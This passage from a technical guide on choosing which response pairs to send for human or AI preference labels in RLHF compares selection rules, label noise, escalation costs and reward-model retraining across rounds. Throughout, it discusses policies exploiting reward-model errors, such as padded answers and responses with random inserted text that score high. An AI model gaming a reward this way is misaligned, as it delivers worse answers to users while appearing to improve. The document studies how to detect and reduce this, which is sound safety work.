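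The rule has a serious weakness in a loop meant to prevent overoptimisation, because it favours pairs whose winner is in doubt, while a policy exploits pairs that the reward model ranks confidently and wrongly. In the padding example with three heads, the padded pair has a gap of 4.0 and a margin of about 0.65, so it scores −3.35. The ordinary pair has a gap of 1.0 and a margin of about 0.16, so it scores −0.84 and the rule would send it to the oracle first. A rule based only on the margin would send the padded pair first.

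### Thompson sampling and quality gaps

Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response from its range of uncertainty and picks the response with the highest draw. Double Thompson sampling repeats the draw until a different response wins, then sends the two winners for comparison. If each draw is uniform over the interval, it sends A and B about 81% of the time on the burn prompt, A and C about 18%, and B and C the rest. D never wins a draw, because its interval ends below the lowest value that A or B can take. The method comes from problems where the aim is to find the best option while wasting few trials on poor ones.

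Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, keep the first winner but choose its rival differently. The rival can be another strong candidate or the response whose comparison with the winner is most uncertain. With A as the winner, the most uncertain rival would be C. An adjustable weight combines the two criteria, and weighting them equally took the fewest comparisons in 38 runs on a two-dimensional mathematical test function. This result is only weak evidence for how to set the weight in language-model training.

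Melikidze and colleagues introduce DeltaUCB, which sends the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward. It calculates the gap by subtracting the lower end of one response's interval from the upper end of the other's. On the burn prompt, it sends A and D, which have a gap of 7.7. A randomised version, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws two sets of rewards and pairs the response with the highest reward in one set with the response with the lowest in the other. It sends A and D about 77% of the time. Both methods rest on the delta learning hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

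InfoMax, Zhao and Jun's rule, double Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB would therefore usually each choose a different pair to label. The label on A and D seems the least informative, since the reward model already gives its predicted answer a probability of at least 75%. But DeltaUCB has an advantage in the training loop because it favours the response with the highest upper bound, which may well be one that the reward model overrates.

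### What ActiveUltraFeedback found

Melikidze and colleagues compared all of these rules except Zhao and Jun's in the same pipeline. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and collected a response to each from all 30 models. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model estimated rewards and spreads, and the selection rule picked one pair of responses per prompt. Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight language model, scored both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred. The heads were retrained after every 64 prompts.

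The researchers used each finished dataset in two tests, both starting from an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They trained a new reward model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2. They also trained a policy by DPO and averaged its scores on school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the judge's average scores for the winning and losing responses.

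| Rule | Policy gain | Reward model gain | Winners' score | Losers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
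| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

MaxMinLCB is another rule for finding the best response, and would send A and B on the burn prompt. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. DeltaQwen uses no labels. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and treats the larger model's response as better.

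A label that is useful to the reward model can be poor training data for the policy. InfoMax's pairs trained a reward model about as well as random pairs did (the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as significant), but they trained a much worse policy. The preferred responses in InfoMax's pairs averaged 3.67, hardly better than the rejected responses in random pairs. A reward model can learn from a comparison between two weak responses, but a policy trained by DPO on the same comparison learns to favour a weak response over a slightly weaker one. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB chose pairs in which both responses were excellent, which left little contrast to learn from.

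DeltaQwen produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, probably because comparing responses from the same two models every time teaches the reward model little about other models' responses.

On three other sets of prompts, InfoMax's policy again did worse than random selection's, and DeltaUCB's again did better. The evidence on reward models is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DeltaUCB's average gains were +0.101 for the policy and +0.282 for the reward model, but the reward model gain was almost the same as in the single run with random selection. On the three other prompt sets, DeltaUCB's reward model beat random selection's by 0.023 to 0.039. The researchers also tuned the active rules on the benchmarks used for the comparison, separately for the policy and the reward model, while random selection has no such settings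 to tune.

Much of DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection in improving the policy depends on training with DPO. With two related training methods, the policy's gains were similar: 0.126 for DeltaUCB and 0.123 for random selection with IPO, and 0.175 and 0.166 with SimPO. InfoMax still performed poorly with both methods, and with IPO it reduced the policy's accuracy in school mathematics from 76% to almost zero.

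With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or the reversed Thompson rule trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. How much money this saves depends on whether an AI judge or human annotators label the pairs. Generating all 30 responses per prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, and judging them all took about 600 more. Judging only the two selected responses per prompt would take about 40 GPU-hours, so with an AI judge, most of the remaining compute would go to generating the responses. Human labels would usually cost far more than generating the responses.

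A developer with a separate reward model can train the policy on pairs other than those sent for labels. Asghari and colleagues first use the label on each prompt's most uncertain pair to update the reward model. The policy then trains on that pair and on the two responses, out of 16, that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. It also trains on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses to a second set of prompts, for which they collect no labels. With simulated labels, this method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match conventional RLHF trained on 200,000. That saving reflects both the choice of pairs and sampling from the current policy throughout.

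### Near-duplicates and gibberish

All these rules score pairs, and a developer who sends the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs can end up with a poor batch. Suppose the reward model has been trained on only five labels about drug doses, so every pair on that subject gets a high score. If each label adds 0.2 to the information, the model's variance on the subject is 1/(5 × 0.2) = 1. Five more labels would halve that, and the next 190 would lower it only from 0.5 to 0.025, but all 195 pairs have the same high score before any of them is labeled.

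Optimal design partly solves this problem. H depends on the features and the predicted preference but not on which response the labeler prefers, so the program can add a pair's term to H as soon as it selects the pair, then recompute the other margins before choosing again. This lowers the priority of similar pairs. The method depends on good features, though, and a reward model that has learned little about a subject may represent it poorly.

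Chen and colleagues instead chose responses for variety alone, using k-center selection, which repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already selected so that no candidate is left far from a selected one. With 1,700 labels, one of two versions of k-center gained 1.33 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.26 on MMLU, compared with 1.18 and 1.00 for random selection. With 1,200 labels, random selection did better on AlpacaEval 2, gaining 1.42 points compared with 0.99 and 0.85 for the two versions of k-center. Results varied by about half a point between runs, so any benefit was small.

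Farthest-first selection also tends to pick garbled text, which is far from everything else, and so do rules that select for uncertainty. InfoMax chose a disproportionate number of responses from small, old models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the erratic quality of these models' responses, which keeps the ensemble uncertain, whereas the large models are reliably good. A developer who samples only the current policy has no small models in the pool, but a policy sampled at a high temperature can also write nonsense.

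Most garbled responses aren't worth labeling, but it is safer to discard only those to which the reward model already gives low rewards. Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high scores to some responses with random text in the middle, and a policy could learn to write such responses. This rule would discard response D, but if the same text had a reward of 3, it would be among the first to send for a label.

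To avoid labeling many similar prompts, the program clusters prompts by their embeddings and caps the number of labels for each cluster. The cap also limits how many labels are wasted when the uncertainty estimate is wrong about a whole subject. It should be high enough that subjects where the reward model really is weak still get more labels than the rest.

Part of the budget should go to pairs drawn at random. These can reveal errors that no flag detects, such as a high reward for apologies, and they show how often the reward model is wrong on the policy's ordinary output. Selected pairs cannot show this because they over-represent difficult cases, which is also why they may need to be reweighted when training the reward model. The selection rule may also not work, and random pairs limit how much of the budget depends on it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in online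 DPO with equal budgets and found random selection hard to beat.

### A batch of 1,000 labels

Suppose the current policy has written eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which makes 560,000 pairs, and the developer can buy 1,000 labels. One reasonable way to choose the pairs is as follows.

1. Draw 200 prompts at random and two responses to each, before applying any filter.
2. For the other prompts, discard pairs with nearly identical responses, and garbled responses with low rewards.
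3. For each remaining prompt, find the pair whose score difference varies most across the ensemble and the pair with the largest plausible gap.
4. Group the prompts into 50 clusters.
5. Select 600 of the uncertain pairs, most uncertain first, with at most 30 from any cluster. Update the uncertainty after each choice.
6. Select 200 of the wide-gap pairs from prompts not yet used, largest gap first, with at most 10 from any cluster.

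If 3% of the prompts (600) are about drug doses, they could take all 600 labels for uncertain pairs without the cap. With the cap, they take 30, and the other 570 labels go to at least 19 other clusters.

The error rates in the next table are invented, but they show what each part of the batch is for.

| Part of the batch | Labels | Share the reward model misjudges | Misjudged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
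| Uncertain pairs | 600 | 35% | 210 |
| Wide-gap pairs | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Random pairs | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The batch contains 270 misjudged pairs, compared with about 200 in a random batch of the same size. Only 20 of the 270 come from the 200 wide-gap pairs, but each is a confident mistake, the kind a policy learns to exploit. The other 180 wide-gap pairs have a clear winner and loser, which makes them the best pairs in the batch for DPO. A developer who trains the policy only through the reward model could move some of the 200 wide-gap labels to the uncertain pairs.

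The error rate is 20% among the random pairs, with a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points either side. The rate among the uncertain pairs is 35%, well above that, so the ensemble is useful for finding errors. If the uncertain pairs' rate had been 22%, the developer would have little reason to trust the ensemble's choices and could give random pairs a larger share of the next batch.

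## Getting reliable labels on the flagged cases

A well-chosen batch helps the reward model only if the labels are correct, and the pairs that a reward model scores unreliably are often hard for people too. A developer therefore has to decide who labels each pair, which answers to allow, and when to pay for a second label.

### Who can serve as the oracle

Crowd workers are the cheapest people to hire, at least for short texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on the recruitment site Prolific checked TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 per label, earning about $12 an hour. Discarded answers can make the real cost much higher than the price per label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" was singular or plural for $0.41 per example, but the researchers discarded so many workers' answers that each usable one cost $0.93. Local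 students cost $0.69 per example. Ignoring the discarded work, the reported prices per correct answer were $0.60 for crowd workers and $0.85 for students, which imply that the crowd workers were right about 69% of the time and the students about 81%.

Comparing two long answers takes more time and often more knowledge. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare legal documents drafted by a language model. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they recruited them, so a label was worth about $4 or $32. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts about $31 an hour to rank long research reports in sets of three. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, so it cost about $25.

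Experts are more consistent than other annotators, but not very consistent. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where people identified techniques of social influence, agreement among experts reached 0.41, compared with 0.29 among non-experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.51. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree because they share a bias.

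An LLM judge costs far less than a human annotator. GPT-5.2 labelled the TikTok comments for $0.001 each, about an eightieth of the human price. But LLM judges' errors on response pairs tend to be systematic. In a small test with 30 pairs and two human annotators, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five LLM judges chose the answer with markdown formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that superficial features such as length and the year of a citation can sway judges, and suggests giving them access to the cited documents. LLM judges are also weak on specialist topics. The judge in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed with experts on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near the experts' fields, but on only 57.3% when the experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately.

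A larger judge does not always agree more closely with people. GPT-5.4-mini's rankings of the legal documents correlated better with the lawyers' rankings than GPT-5.4's did (0.61 compared with 0.38), although each ranking covered only three levels of quality. The worst case for the selective loop is a judge that shares the reward model's bias. A judge that also overrates long answers would confirm the reward model's error on the padded pair, and training on the label the developer paid for would make that error worse.

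Gold reward models cost almost nothing to query and return the same label every time, but they are useful mainly in experiments, because a developer who had one good enough to serve as the oracle could usually train the policy against it directly.

### Hard pairs get the noisiest labels

Judges agree less often when two responses are close in quality. Hwang and colleagues had two experts judge every pair of reports, with ties allowed. The experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs that compared the best system with the worst, but on only 55.3% of pairs that compared the two best systems. The LLM judge's agreement with the experts fell further, from 83.7% on the first kind of pair to 43.4% on the second.

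People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their first choices. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better, though there were only 29 of the latter. If each choice were an independent, error-prone reading of a fixed preference, these rates would mean that choices matched the preference about 85% and 71% of the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) also found more agreement when preferences were strong, in this case between people who read responses and people who heard them. The two groups agreed on 53% of prompts overall, and on a much larger share of those where both had a strong preference.

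This much label noise matters a great deal in a selected batch. The batch described earlier contained 600 uncertain pairs, of which the reward model got 210 wrong. Suppose the labels are right 70% of the time, both on the pairs the reward model gets right and on those it gets wrong. They would correct 147 of its 210 errors but contradict 117 of its 390 correct predictions. The 264 labels that contradict the reward model are the ones that change it most, and 44% of them would be wrong.

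Some flags do not find the pairs that people disagree on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators chose different winners in 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other. A small difference in reward did not identify these pairs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, where guessing gives 0.50, so the reward models ranked contested pairs about as confidently as the rest. LLM judges did not identify them either, since they named a winner as often on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

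Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, while factual errors and garbled output contributed to 14% and 24%. The padded pair could therefore divide annotators too, because some people prefer long answers. Collecting more labels would only measure how many people do. A developer who wants concise answers has to say so in the instructions to annotators.

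Models can learn to predict such disagreement, but not yet well. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response, and the best predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.65. That might be enough to decide which flagged pairs should get several labels.

### Letting a language model label the easy pairs

If a language model labels the easy pairs correctly, people need to label only the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLTHF* on two existing sets of human comparisons, HH-RLHF (161,000 examples from conversations with a chatbot) and TL;DR (93,000 examples based on summaries of Reddit posts).

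1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. The program then sorts the same pairs by how far the labelled winner's reward exceeds the loser's.
3. Labels at the top of the list fit the patterns that the reward model has learned, and most of them are right. Labels at the bottom conflict with those patterns or fit none, and many are wrong. Two sharp bends in the curve of sorted scores roughly mark where these regions begin.
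4. The program reverses the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model contradicts them most strongly. People label pairs starting from the edge of that group.
5. The next training set contains the human labels, each repeated four times, and GPT-4o's labels from the upper part of the list. It leaves out a buffer of doubtful pairs, which shrinks from round to round.
6. A new reward model trains on this set, and the process repeats from the sorting step.
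7. The last reward model relabels the whole dataset, and the policy trains on the result by DPO.

Steps 2 to 6 ran on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter per round. In total, people labelled 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of TL;DR (about 6,500). On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%, and on TL;DR it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Spreading the labels over several rounds improved results by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, but very small batches brought no clear benefit.

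The next table shows how often each trained policy's answers beat those of the model before DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 4,000 test examples from each dataset.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results are weak evidence about human labelling, because Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues changed many of the human labels. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. The oracle was therefore in effect a gold reward model, and building it had required the full set of human labels. With the original labels on every pair, the HH-RLHF policy won 51.0% of the time instead of 55.7%.

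They add this step because human errors mix with the hard pairs that the method sends to people, so wrong labels would spread through later rounds. Real annotators would make such errors, and each error would enter the next training set four times.

It is also unclear how much the choice of pairs contributed. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repeated labels and the buffer, the same number of targeted human labels raised it only to 75.8%. The random baseline, as the paper describes it, had neither, so a fairer comparison would use both with the random labels.

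*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, also divides the labeling between people and a language model, but its method learns which pairs should go to people. This requires some pairs labeled by both, and a developer would have to pay for those labels before saving any money.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, a method for training robots that divides the labelling in a similar way while the policy is still learning. A small model scores how well camera images match a description such as "open the door", then labels the clip with the higher total score as the better of two. ROVED keeps the label if the reward model broadly agrees with it, and reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand. The pairs in between are uncertain, and ROVED sends some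 of them to the oracle, whose answers also improve the small model.

On eight simulated tasks, ROVED matched an earlier method, PEBBLE, with 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels. When the small model had already learned a related task, the reduction rose to 75% to 90%. Sending random pairs to the oracle worked less well than sending uncertain ones, but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels. Much of the reduction therefore came from using the small model's labels, not just from choosing uncertain pairs for the oracle.

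Both RLTHF and ROVED override a label when the reward model strongly contradicts it, which is risky when the aim is to find the reward model's confident mistakes. Suppose the reward model adds 0.02 points per word. A padded 550-word answer then leads its 200-word rival by 7 points, and the reward model puts the chance that the short answer is better below one in a thousand. If the cheap labeller had rightly preferred the short answer, ROVED's rule would reverse that label without any check by the oracle. A loop meant to reduce overoptimisation should send such pairs to the oracle.

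### Ties, skipped pairs and written reasons

If annotators have to pick a winner between near-identical answers, like the two about gold hoarding, the reward model is trained on a random pick as if it were a preference. Allowing ties avoids this, and the reward model can be trained on a tie to predict a 50% chance that each answer is preferred.

Ties make agreement harder to interpret. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55.0% of all pairs when it counted as a disagreement for one expert to choose a tie and the other a winner, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. The paper describes the lenient rule as half credit, but that could raise agreement to 77.5% at most, so the calculation must have been more generous. Either way, the experts disagreed more often about whether one report was better than about which report was better.

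"Cannot judge" needs to be a separate answer, because it means someone else should look at the pair. Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. In a follow-up study, Hwang and colleagues allowed skipping but asked annotators to avoid it, because leaving out the skipped cases would make the sample too easy. When a developer chooses which pairs to send for labels, the skipped pairs are likely to include some the developer most wanted labeled, so they should go to a specialist.

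In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a further option, to say that neither response is valid. They collected three to five labels for each of more than 40,000 pairs, using specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English, and dropped a pair if any annotator chose "neither". For a flagged pair, that answer can be useful because, if an invalid response has a high reward, the developer can pair it with a sound answer and get a label that corrects the reward.

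Wang and colleagues' other filters would do more damage in a selective loop. They kept the three labels that agreed best on each pair and removed the pair if even those differed widely. Agreement on the remaining data was 0.89 (1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.39 for the unfiltered labels of an earlier dataset in the same series, but those annotators rated each response separately, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Applying these filters to flagged pairs could discard many of the cases the loop was built to find.

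Written reasons help a developer check whether annotators understood the task, but they are less useful for detecting bias. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang and colleagues asked for one or two sentences per label. Of these reasons, 90.1% mentioned something close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness, and only 5.9% mentioned style, but people may not notice what sways them. Yang and colleagues repeated 300 of the lawyers' comparisons after changing which document was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the better document's advantage over chance. Some of that may be legitimate, since thorough legal work tends to be long. Counting how often the longer response wins is a better check for this bias than reading the reasons.

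### Repeat labels and escalation

If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Taking the majority of three labels instead of buying one triples the price and raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. A developer can get the same accuracy for less by buying two labels and adding a third only when they differ. The first two differ 42% of the time, so the average is 2.42 labels per pair.

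Adding annotators does not remove the errors they share. Suppose that on 25% of pairs every annotator wrongly prefers the longer answer, and that on the others each is right 93% of the time. Each annotator is then right 70% of the time, but a majority vote of three is right only 74% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 75%. In the lawyers' labels, a single comparison favoured the document that Yang and colleagues had designed to be better only 66.9% of the time, while rankings pooled from many comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. Pooling removed much of the random error, but it could not remove the lawyers' shared preference for length.

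For training a reward model, it is often better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs several times. If each label has a 70% chance of being right, using 1,000 labels on 1,000 pairs gives about 700 right labels and 300 wrong ones, a surplus of 400 right labels. Labelling 333 pairs three times each and taking the majority gives about 261 right and 72 wrong, a surplus of 189. Repeat labels make more sense when only a few pairs are worth labelling, or when one wrong label would do a lot of harm.

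Even many repeat labels may not settle a contested pair. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a real preference requires about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance from an even split. Lee applies the formula to comparisons between whole models, but the arithmetic is the same for one pair. It takes about 66 labels if 70% of people prefer the first response, and 263 if 60% do. Training the reward model on the recorded split among a few annotators takes fewer labels.

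Escalation sends only some pairs to an expert. The next table compares several ways to label the 600 uncertain pairs. It assumes that crowd workers are right 70% of the time and cost $1 per label, that experts are right 90% of the time, and that all errors are independent. The two expert prices come from Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Reward model's errors corrected (of 210) | Correct predictions contradicted (of 390) | Cost with $4 experts | Cost with $32 experts |
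|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd label | 147 | 117 | $600 | $600 |
| Two crowd labels, a third if they differ | 165 | 84 | $1,452 | $1,452 |
| One crowd label, an expert if it contradicts the reward model | 132 | 12 | $1,656 | $9,048 |
| Two crowd labels, an expert if they differ | 182 | 51 | $2,208 | $9,264 |
| An expert for every pair | 189 | 39 | $2,400 | $19,200 |

Having experts check only the labels that contradict the reward model removes nearly all the false corrections, but it corrects fewer errors than a single crowd label does, because the experts wrongly reject a tenth of the good corrections. The 63 labels that wrongly agree with the reward model also go unchecked. Sending a pair to an expert when two annotators disagree corrects 50 more errors for a similar number of expert labels. If expert labels cost $4 each, this saves less than a tenth of the cost of having an expert label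 every pair, which hardly justifies the extra step. At $32 each, it halves the cost.

### What a simulated oracle leaves out

Most of the selection experiments described so far, including those on SHF-CAS, used a gold reward model or an LLM judge as the oracle. This is a good way to test whether a selection rule finds the reward model's errors, because researchers can label every pair, count the errors exactly and repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Doing the same with human labelers would be far too expensive.

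People are probably less reliable on flagged pairs than on random ones, but a simulated oracle is usually equally reliable on both, so simulations probably make selection look better than it would with human labels. Adding random errors at a fixed rate does not solve this problem. If people labelled 85% of random pairs and 71% of flagged pairs correctly, a simulation with a 15% error rate on all pairs would give the selection rule about half as many wrong labels as people would.

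Drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry formula is more realistic, because it makes close pairs noisier. If the gold rewards differ by 0.5, the better response has only a 62% chance of winning. But the errors are still independent, so a simulated majority vote improves with every added label, even on pairs where real annotators would share a preference for long answers that more votes wouldn't correct. Before trusting a simulation, a developer could have two people label a few hundred flagged pairs and as many random ones, then set the error rate for each group so that simulated annotators disagree as often as the two people did.

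## Updating the reward model and the policy over repeated rounds

When the labels for a round arrive, the developer retrains the reward model before the policy. Otherwise, the policy would train for another round on a reward model with errors that the new labels have just revealed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same order within a training run, where a scoring model learns from human-labelled samples in each iteration before it scores the unlabelled ones.

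By the second round, the developer has labels, reward models and policies from earlier rounds and must decide how much of each to keep. Wolf and colleagues compared the options in their four-round simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, they trained a new reward model on the gold labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

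### Old labels and new labels

Suppose most of the new labels in the padding example compare a padded answer with a concise one, and the concise one nearly always wins. If the developer continues training the old reward model on these labels alone, the 0.02 points it gives per word could easily turn into a penalty of 0.01. For two ordinary answers that differ by 50 words, the model would predict that 38% of people prefer the longer one, when in fact 73% do. Its accuracy on such pairs would fall from 73% to 27%. The next policy would write answers that are too short, and the developer would have to buy more labels to correct the reward model.

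*FLoRA* (2025) describes this problem in robotics and calls it catastrophic reward forgetting. After a robot had learned to close a drawer, the researchers fine-tuned its reward model on a small number of preferences about its movement style. The new reward model gave high rewards in only a narrow range of situations, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far is the simplest protection. Wolf and colleagues compared this with training on only the latest round and on a sample drawn from across the rounds that was the size of one round. Using all the labels gave the best gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit came from having more labels.

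The first reward model was trained on only 1,000 labels, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Adding 3,000 labels may therefore have helped more than it would help a developer who starts with 50,000. But that developer would lose far more by training only on the new labels.

Industrial experience supports keeping the old labels. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained each reward model on all the preference labels collected so far. The table shows how often four of these reward models correctly ranked pairs from each batch.

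| Reward model trained on labels up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch, but its successor regained that accuracy without getting worse on older batches. In a second set of labels, from conversations the annotators held themselves, accuracy on the next batch was only 50% to 55%. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to keeping their annotation guidelines almost unchanged.

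The users and the product changed between batches, as well as the policy. The description of this test also doesn't mention holding pairs out of training, so some of the recovery on each new batch may be memorisation. Memorisation doesn't affect the low scores on future batches.

A developer who keeps all the labels can usually start each reward model afresh from the same pretrained network, as Wolf and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both did. With four rounds of 1,000 labels, this means training on 10,000 pairs in total instead of 4,000, which takes little compute compared with training the policy. If the model continued from its old weights instead, it would train on the oldest labels again in every round and could start to memorise them.

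Continuing to train the same reward model makes more sense than retraining from scratch when labels arrive in a steady stream. Asghari and colleagues update their reward model after every 64 labels, so retraining from scratch each time would mean more than 3,000 training runs for 200,000 labels. They select response pairs but not prompts, so each batch covers roughly the same range of subjects as the last. A developer who also selects prompts cannot count on this, and should mix some old labels into every update.

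### Weighting a selected sample

Labels from a selective loop do not represent the policy's output. Suppose a detector flags 10% of the pool, and the developer spends 80% of the labels on flagged pairs and the rest on random pairs from the other 90%. To make the labels represent the pool, each pair needs a weight equal to its group's share of the pool divided by its share of the labels:

- flagged pairs: 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125
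- other pairs: 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

Measuring accuracy on the whole pool requires these weights. Suppose the reward model ranks 60% of flagged pairs and 80% of other pairs correctly. Flagged pairs make up 80% of the labelled set, so its raw accuracy there is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. They make up only 10% of the pool, so its accuracy on the whole pool is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%.

Raw accuracy can also hide forgetting. Suppose that after retraining, accuracy rises to 75% on fresh flagged pairs but falls to 78% on the other pairs. Raw accuracy rises from 64% to 75.6%, while weighted accuracy falls from 78% to 77.7%.

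The weighted figure is less precise than the number of labels suggests, because 90% of it depends on 20% of the labels. With 1,000 labels, its 95% margin of error is about 5 points either side, compared with 2.6 for 1,000 random pairs. The weighted figure is also wrong if the selection rule took only the most uncertain flagged pairs, because the 60% would then apply only to those pairs. A developer who set aside some labels for pairs drawn from the whole pool before any filtering can measure accuracy on those pairs without weights.

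Using the same weights to train the reward model would largely undo the selection. Each ordinary pair would count 36 times as much as a flagged one, and 800 flagged pairs would together have the influence of 100. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives weights that remove the bias from selection. They helped in cases like linear regression, where a model has too few parameters to fit everything and an unrepresentative sample pulls it away from the best overall fit. In neural networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data, the bias could improve performance on new data.

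The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this statistical bias from overfitting bias, which arises when the loss is measured on the model's own training data. Selected pairs tend to be harder than average, which makes the loss look too high, while overfitting tends to make it look too low. Correcting only the statistical bias can therefore make the loss estimate less accurate.

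Overoptimisation is another reason to leave out the weights when training a large reward model. The weights make the labels match the current pool, but training the policy can turn a kind of response that makes up 10% of the pool into its usual answer. Weights are more useful for a small head on frozen embeddings, trained with many more labels than it has parameters. A possible compromise is to take the square root of each weight, which reduces the ratio between the weights of ordinary and flagged pairs from 36 to 6.

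### Restarting the policy or continuing

After training a new reward model, the developer can retrain the policy from its first checkpoint or continue from where the last round ended. Restarting discards the previous round's policy training, but it also removes whatever the policy learned from the old reward model's errors.

Wolf and colleagues found restarting the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Prolonged training had also made its responses less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives to learn from. As a compromise, they started each round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters at the beginning and end of the previous round. Performance improved steadily each round, particularly with the larger reward model, but the runs that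 had overoptimised most did not recover, and the method did not match restarting within four rounds.

Ackermann and colleagues continued training the policy from the previous round and got better results. The strength of the KL penalty may explain the difference. They used a coefficient of 0.05, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001 and let the policy reach KL divergences above 200. The reward scales differ, so the coefficients are not directly comparable, but a policy that has gone less wrong is presumably easier to correct. Continuing is therefore safest if the developer stopped the previous round early.

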